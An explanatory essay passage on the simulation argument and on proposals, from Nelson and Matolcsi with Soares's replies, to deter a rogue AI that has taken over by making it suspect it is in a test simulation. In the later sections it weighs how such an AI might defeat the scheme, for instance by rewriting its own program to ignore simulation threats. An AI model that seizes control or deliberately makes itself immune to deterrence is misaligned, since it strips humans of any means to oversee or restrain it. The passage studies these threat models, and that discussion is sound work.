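Bostrom adds a principle of indifference to get from these fractions to a belief about yourself. If you know that 99 percent of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other relevant evidence, you should be 99 percent confident that you do too. He doesn't conclude that we live in a simulation, because one of the other two alternatives may be true. Chalmers puts the probability that we live in one at about 25 percent. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) says he thinks this figure is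 far too high.

### Why anyone would run one

In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) asks how the makers of a simulated world could justify deceiving its inhabitants and subjecting them to the cruelty and suffering we see around us. A civilization that cared about simulated people might refuse to simulate the Black Death for the same reason you would press the button.

But these scruples would have to be nearly universal to change the calculation much. Suppose half of all mature civilizations would like to run ancestor simulations, and moral concern stops all but one in a thousand of those. There would still be 50 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, so 98 percent of people would live in simulations. Even within a single civilization, one group without these scruples could run the simulations if it had enough computers and nobody enforced a ban.

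Concern for simulated people is also a reason to create some. If a contented simulated day is worth having, a civilization with spare computers could provide many of them. A kind simulator would leave plagues out of its version of history, so this motive would add many people with experiences like those of someone enjoying a quiet holiday, but few with experiences like those of someone dying of plague.

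A kind civilization might still simulate suffering to help people who suffered in the past. For example, if a woman died after an hour of agony, her descendants could not change that hour, but they could run 999 simulations of it and follow each one with relief and a long, happy life. If a person in that hour should consider herself equally likely to be the original woman or any one of the 999 simulated women, she should be 99.9 percent confident that relief is coming.

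Whether this helps anyone depends on how we count duplicates. If identical experiences count separately, the civilization has created 999 more hours of agony and the original woman still dies without relief. If duplicates count only once, the simulations add the relief without adding any pain. The simulators would also have to reproduce her experience exactly, and the records they would need are probably gone. They could instead simulate every hour of agony that anyone might have had, but some of those hours would belong to people who never existed.

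An indifferent simulator would have no moral qualms about simulating us. *Our Reality* suggests that the simulator is a paperclip maximizer, an AI like Clippy with a single arbitrary goal. In this scenario, the AI expects to meet rivals as it spreads through space, so it simulates species like ours to learn what kinds of AI they tend to build. If so, it is not surprising that history contains so much suffering and has no satisfying plot, or that we seem to be living shortly before the arrival of very powerful AI.

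This explanation is too flexible to be convincing. *Our Reality* counts both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physical laws in favor of the hypothesis, while admitting that the two are in tension. One commenter adds that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule. An AI that wanted only a forecast could use a much cruder model, perhaps one with no conscious beings in it.

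Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would have a good reason to run large numbers of these simulations. A research project could usually cover a small place and a short time, and recreating a world like ours for fun would be rather sadistic. He thinks the simulation argument loses much of its force if it has to rely on the possibility that future beings might have motives we can't imagine, because it was supposed to show that our own picture of the world gives us reason to doubt our situation.

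He also doubts that the simulations would take few resources. In a brain, a timing difference of a few milliseconds can determine which group of cells a signal works with, and slow electrical waves affect when cells fire. If experience depends on such physical details, a simulator would have to build something physically much more like a brain, because storing numbers that describe the details wouldn't be enough. *N* would then be far smaller than Bostrom assumes.

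### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson asks what you should do if you may be in a simulation but have no clues about which kind. By "should" he means only what would satisfy ordinary human preferences, such as to live longer, avoid pain and have some influence, and for other people to live longer and avoid pain. Based on why people make simulations today, he guesses that most simulations would be for entertainment.

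| If simulators tend to ... | then you should ... |
|---|---|
| stop before all of history has run | live more for today |
| use simple programs for people far from the action | care less about your effects on distant people |
| choose worlds that resemble their own past | make your world look likely to become rich |
| prefer pivotal events | take part in them and keep them from ending |
| want entertainment | be funny, heroic, strange or otherwise dramatic |
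| play the parts of famous people | keep the famous people around you happy and interested in you |
| reward and punish the inhabitants | live in a way they would praise |

Hanson imagines a simulation of a party on the eve of the millennium, run so that one person from the future can attend. If that guest goes out for a walk, the program may erase everyone at the party and create people in the street instead. A simulated partygoer who wants to go on living should persuade everyone to stay. She also has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because in her simulation she will never retire and Ethiopia does not exist.

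The adjustments are smaller for someone who is unsure whether they live in a simulation. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that you do, and that in a simulation half of all distant people would be simple programs that feel nothing. A donation to distant people then does 90 percent as much good on average as it would if all of them could feel, a difference that would rarely change your decision to donate. Even if you were 99 percent sure that you lived in a simulation, the donation would do about half as much good.

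The advice to care less about distant people doesn't assume that simulated people matter less. Hanson expects you to care less about programs that only imitate a person, like extras mumbling in the background of a film, but a simulated neighbor with a mind like yours would still matter as much as anyone else.

Some of the advice conflicts. Hanson lists violence among the things that make a story entertaining, but a simulator who punishes wrongdoing would presumably not reward it. Without some idea of which motive is more common among simulators, you can't tell which advice to follow. More fundamentally, Godfrey-Smith argues that if you seriously suspect you are in a simulation, you should also suspect that the simulators made up your memories, including whatever you know about why people make simulations.

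Hanson notes that most of this advice would no longer apply if every simulation faithfully reproduced all of history, including the indefinite future. The exception is the advice for people who want to influence the real world. From inside a simulation, they could do that only by affecting whoever is watching, and they would probably never find out whether they had succeeded.

### Squid people and bookshelves

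A separate objection is that the proportion of people who are simulated may not equal the probability that you are. Imagine waking up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says that nine simulated people and one unsimulated person are in identical rooms, each with a different number from 1 to 10, assigned at random. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90 percent confident that you are simulated. But if the sign adds that the nine simulated people are squid-like creatures with tentacles, you can tell from your arms that you are the unsimulated person.

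Our ordinary picture of the world seems closer to the squid case. You build that picture from what you can see, such as the particular books on your shelf, and then add a future in which your descendants run many ancestor simulations. But they won't have a record of your bookshelf, so none of their simulations will contain exactly those books. In this picture, no simulated person sees what you see, so you can tell that you are the original.

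That feels like a trick, because nobody thinks a bookshelf can prove that its owner isn't simulated. But it is hard to explain why the books don't settle the matter when the absence of tentacles does. Bostrom's principle applies to people with experiences "like ours", which leaves open how similar the experiences have to be. If a future government cared so much about simulated people that it permitted only simulations of extremely happy ones, it isn't obvious whether someone with a toothache could conclude that she isn't simulated.

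A better version of the argument compares two possibilities. In one, your bookshelf is in an unsimulated history, and your descendants simulate people who own other books. In the other, the unsimulated people owned other books, and your bookshelf is in one of their simulations. Suppose that before looking, you had no reason to expect your collection in one history rather than another. If there are 100 simulated histories for each unsimulated one, your collection is 100 times as likely to be in a simulated history, so you are about 99 percent likely to be simulated, even though nobody else owns the same books.

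This version depends on how probable we consider each picture of the world before we look at the evidence, and it is hard to say which pictures deserve similar probabilities. If we expect our descendants to simulate only squid people, perhaps we should take equally seriously a world where squid people simulate only humans. We may also have to consider much stranger pictures, each containing more simulated people than the last. If each picture gains weight in proportion to the number of people it contains, the most extravagant ones could dominate our beliefs, much as the mugger in Pascal's mugging could always name more victims. And if the universe contains infinitely many people with your experiences, dividing your confidence equally among them gives each a probability of zero.

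### Threatening a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using this kind of uncertainty to restrain a dangerous AI. *Things that could go wrong* (2007) describes the plan as a possible last line of defense that would work by persuading the AI it may be in a simulation designed to deter unfriendly behavior.

Suppose humanity might build a friendly AI or might lose control to a rogue one. People announce in advance that if they succeed, their friendly AI will simulate rogue AIs that have just seized power and will shut down any that harm the humans around them. A real rogue AI that believes the announcement can't tell whether it is simulated, so it may spare the humans in case it is.

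*Message to Any Future AI* addresses this argument to machines. It tells them that they are probably in a test of their benevolence toward humans, with an unknown number of levels. An AI that passed and found itself in a larger world would have to consider that that world might be another test.

*Things that could go wrong* points out that a rogue AI might destroy the world before it considers simulations. Before learning anything about the outside world, the AI might also change its own program to ignore threats based on simulations. Anyone who then simulated it would find that it had already made this change, so threatening it would be useless. This protects every rogue AI only if they all make the change and regard the simulations as threats.

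The plan also depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it wants to complete a very long calculation. If it is in a simulation, the computer outside really carries out every step, so shutting the simulation down would deprive the AI of something it values. But suppose it wants paperclips made of actual metal, as the conservationist wants actual oaks. A simulated AI of that kind would gain nothing from a universe full of simulated paperclips, so it might accept being shut down if that improved the real AI's chances.

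### How much a simulated outcome counts

This example shows how these preferences affect the choice. An agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is simulated. She knows that if she is, someone created her only to pressure the real agent. She can comply with the demand or refuse.

| | If she is real | If she is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 50 | −100 |

If she counts simulated outcomes as much as real ones, complying scores (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 10) = 0. Refusing scores (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25, so she should comply.

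Now suppose that she gives simulated outcomes a weight of only 0.001. Complying scores (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 0.01), which is about −5. Refusing scores (0.5 × 50) − (0.5 × 0.1), or about 25, so she should refuse. If the weight is *w*, the two options are equally good when

−10 + 10*w* = 50 − 100*w*,

so *w* = 60/110 = 6/11, or about 0.55. She should comply if her weight is higher than this and refuse if it is lower.

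More generally, if she thinks she is simulated with probability *p*, she should comply when *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 6/11.

| Weight on simulated outcomes | She complies if the probability that she is simulated is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 6/11 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 0 | she never has a reason to comply |

Two agents can therefore agree about the probability that they are simulated and still make different choices. As with the button, a refusal alone doesn't show whether the reason is doubt or indifference. The person making the threat can compensate for a low weight by running more simulations. If an agent's weight is 0.001, about 550 simulations for each real agent would be enough, as long as she treats herself as equally likely to be any of them.

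A simulation depends on the computer that runs it, which is a good reason to look after the computer. Someone who spends her time winning inside a simulation while the computer's power supply fails will soon lose everything. This dependence can also make low weights for simulated events seem sensible, but it doesn't show that pain in the simulation matters less. If refusing leads to torture in the simulation, an agent with a weight of 0.001 treats it as a thousandth as bad as the same torture outside, even though she will feel it herself if she turns out to be simulated.

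A commenter on *Our Reality* defines reality as "whatever you should consider relevant." Even if most instances of his mind are in simulations, he thinks he plausibly shouldn't care what happens to them, so he regards the unsimulated physical world as his reality. Another commenter replies that he does care whether his own instance suddenly stops existing. More evidence about the number of simulations wouldn't settle their disagreement.

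### If the outside world is a simulation too

The agent in the example assumes that the world where refusing will bring her 50 units is unsimulated, but it may also be a simulation. She would then be choosing between effects in two simulated worlds, with no reason to discount only one of them. If both have a weight of 0.001, complying scores 0 and refusing scores −0.025, so she should comply after all.

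This reply works only if she is nearly certain that the outside world is simulated. Let *r* be the probability that it isn't. The outcomes she called real then have an average weight of *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.001. She should comply only if 0.001 is more than 6/11 of that average, which requires *r* to be below about 1 in 1,200. If she thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that the outside world isn't simulated, she should refuse.

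The reply also depends on her giving a simulation within a simulation the same weight as one run directly from the unsimulated world. If she instead multiplies by 0.001 at each level, the outer world gets 0.001 and the inner one gets 0.000001. The ratio between them is still 1,000 to 1, so she refuses.

### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes offering the AI a reward outside the simulation. If humanity builds a friendly AI and spreads through the universe, humanity should simulate many societies that are about to lose control of their AIs. A simulated AI that takes over passes the simulators' test if it leaves the humans unharmed and changes its own program so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

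An AI that passes gets ten planets in the outside world, while one that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on. Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible for making paperclips, and let *p* be the probability that it is simulated. If it spares the humans, it ends up with one fewer planet if it is real and ten more if it is simulated. It therefore gains on average if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/11.

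Such an AI might give simulated paperclips no weight, in which case Nelson's threat would have no effect on it. But Matolcsi's planets would be outside the simulation, so the AI would give them full weight.

Matolcsi wants to avoid making threats, so he proposes that every being the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. Actors from outside could play the humans, or the humans could receive a happy afterlife. The AI can't be an actor, so the simulators would have obligations to it even if it failed the test. Under this rule, an AI so miserable that it could never be glad to exist can infer that these simulators didn't create it, and it is then free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he thinks the rule is more important.

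The AI may give up more than one planet by sparing humanity, because turning the whole Earth into a factory could let it launch its spaceships sooner. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Competition from aliens might raise the loss to at most one hundred-millionth per year. Matolcsi thinks survivors could offer more than that.

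### Could the survivors pay enough?

Nate Soares, who had earlier argued that decision theory won't save us from such an AI, doubts that the survivors would have enough resources for it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different outcomes of a quantum event occur in different branches of reality. You might give humanity a 20 percent chance of success because you don't know how hard the problem is. But if it is very hard, humanity may fail in nearly all the branches that start from today.

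If success required 75 quantum events to turn out in our favor, each with even odds, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) would succeed. Soares thinks the survivors in that branch could hardly buy a single star for those who failed, even by spending everything they had.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to come from branches that split off today. A civilization that diverged from ours two hundred years ago might have had a much better chance of surviving and could still think of the same plan. Soares answers that such a civilization would have many other doomed populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours in particular. Including these earlier branches therefore makes it more likely that some survivors exist, but less likely that they would use their resources to save us.

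Another critic suggests that an AI that wins could run simulations of its own. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, for an average of 10,000. If the AI has the other 99 percent chance and would run 200,000, its average is 198,000. A young AI would then have only about a 5 percent chance of being in a simulation run by humans.

If nobody rewards either choice in these extra simulations, they don't change the decision of an AI that wants only real planets. Sparing the humans in them neither gains nor loses it any. Its decision still depends on how likely it is to be real compared with being in a human simulation. To change the outcome, the victorious AI would have to reward simulated AIs for refusing to spare the humans, and Matolcsi expects that humans who want to save Earth would offer more. The extra simulations could matter more to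 an AI that cares about what happens inside its own simulation.

Soares also argues that running the simulations doesn't help, and neither does running more of them. In his view, the AI should instead ask how many planets the survivors would give it in total. Matolcsi agrees that an ideal maximizer of expected utility would be indifferent between a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each and one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. He prefers the million simulations because a real AI might reason less ideally and be influenced by how likely it is to be in a simulation.

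### Would the survivors want to pay?

Under the plan, the survivors give up ten planets in a world where humanity won to save one in a world where it lost. If each outcome has a 50 percent chance and the survivors compensate only one simulated AI, they give up five planets on average and save half a planet. Someone who wants only to maximize total happiness has no reason to accept this. Matolcsi, who cares a lot about his friends and their children not being killed, thinks it is a good deal.

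Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he worries that he would change his mind after surviving. His friends would be safe, a million years might have passed, and ten planets would seem like a lot to give up to rescue strangers in a world he could never visit. He would then be like someone who has already seen Omega's coin land tails.

One commenter doubts that anything we do today could bind our later selves, just as an adult would ignore his childhood vow to spend all his wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answers that the adult might keep the promise if it cost only one hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter replies that even this would matter to someone who could always use more resources to get more of what he ultimately values.

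The AI would have to guess whether the survivors will hand over the ten planets. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, the offer is worth five planets to it on average. It should then spare the humans if the probability that it is in one of their simulations is above 1/6, rather than above 1/11.
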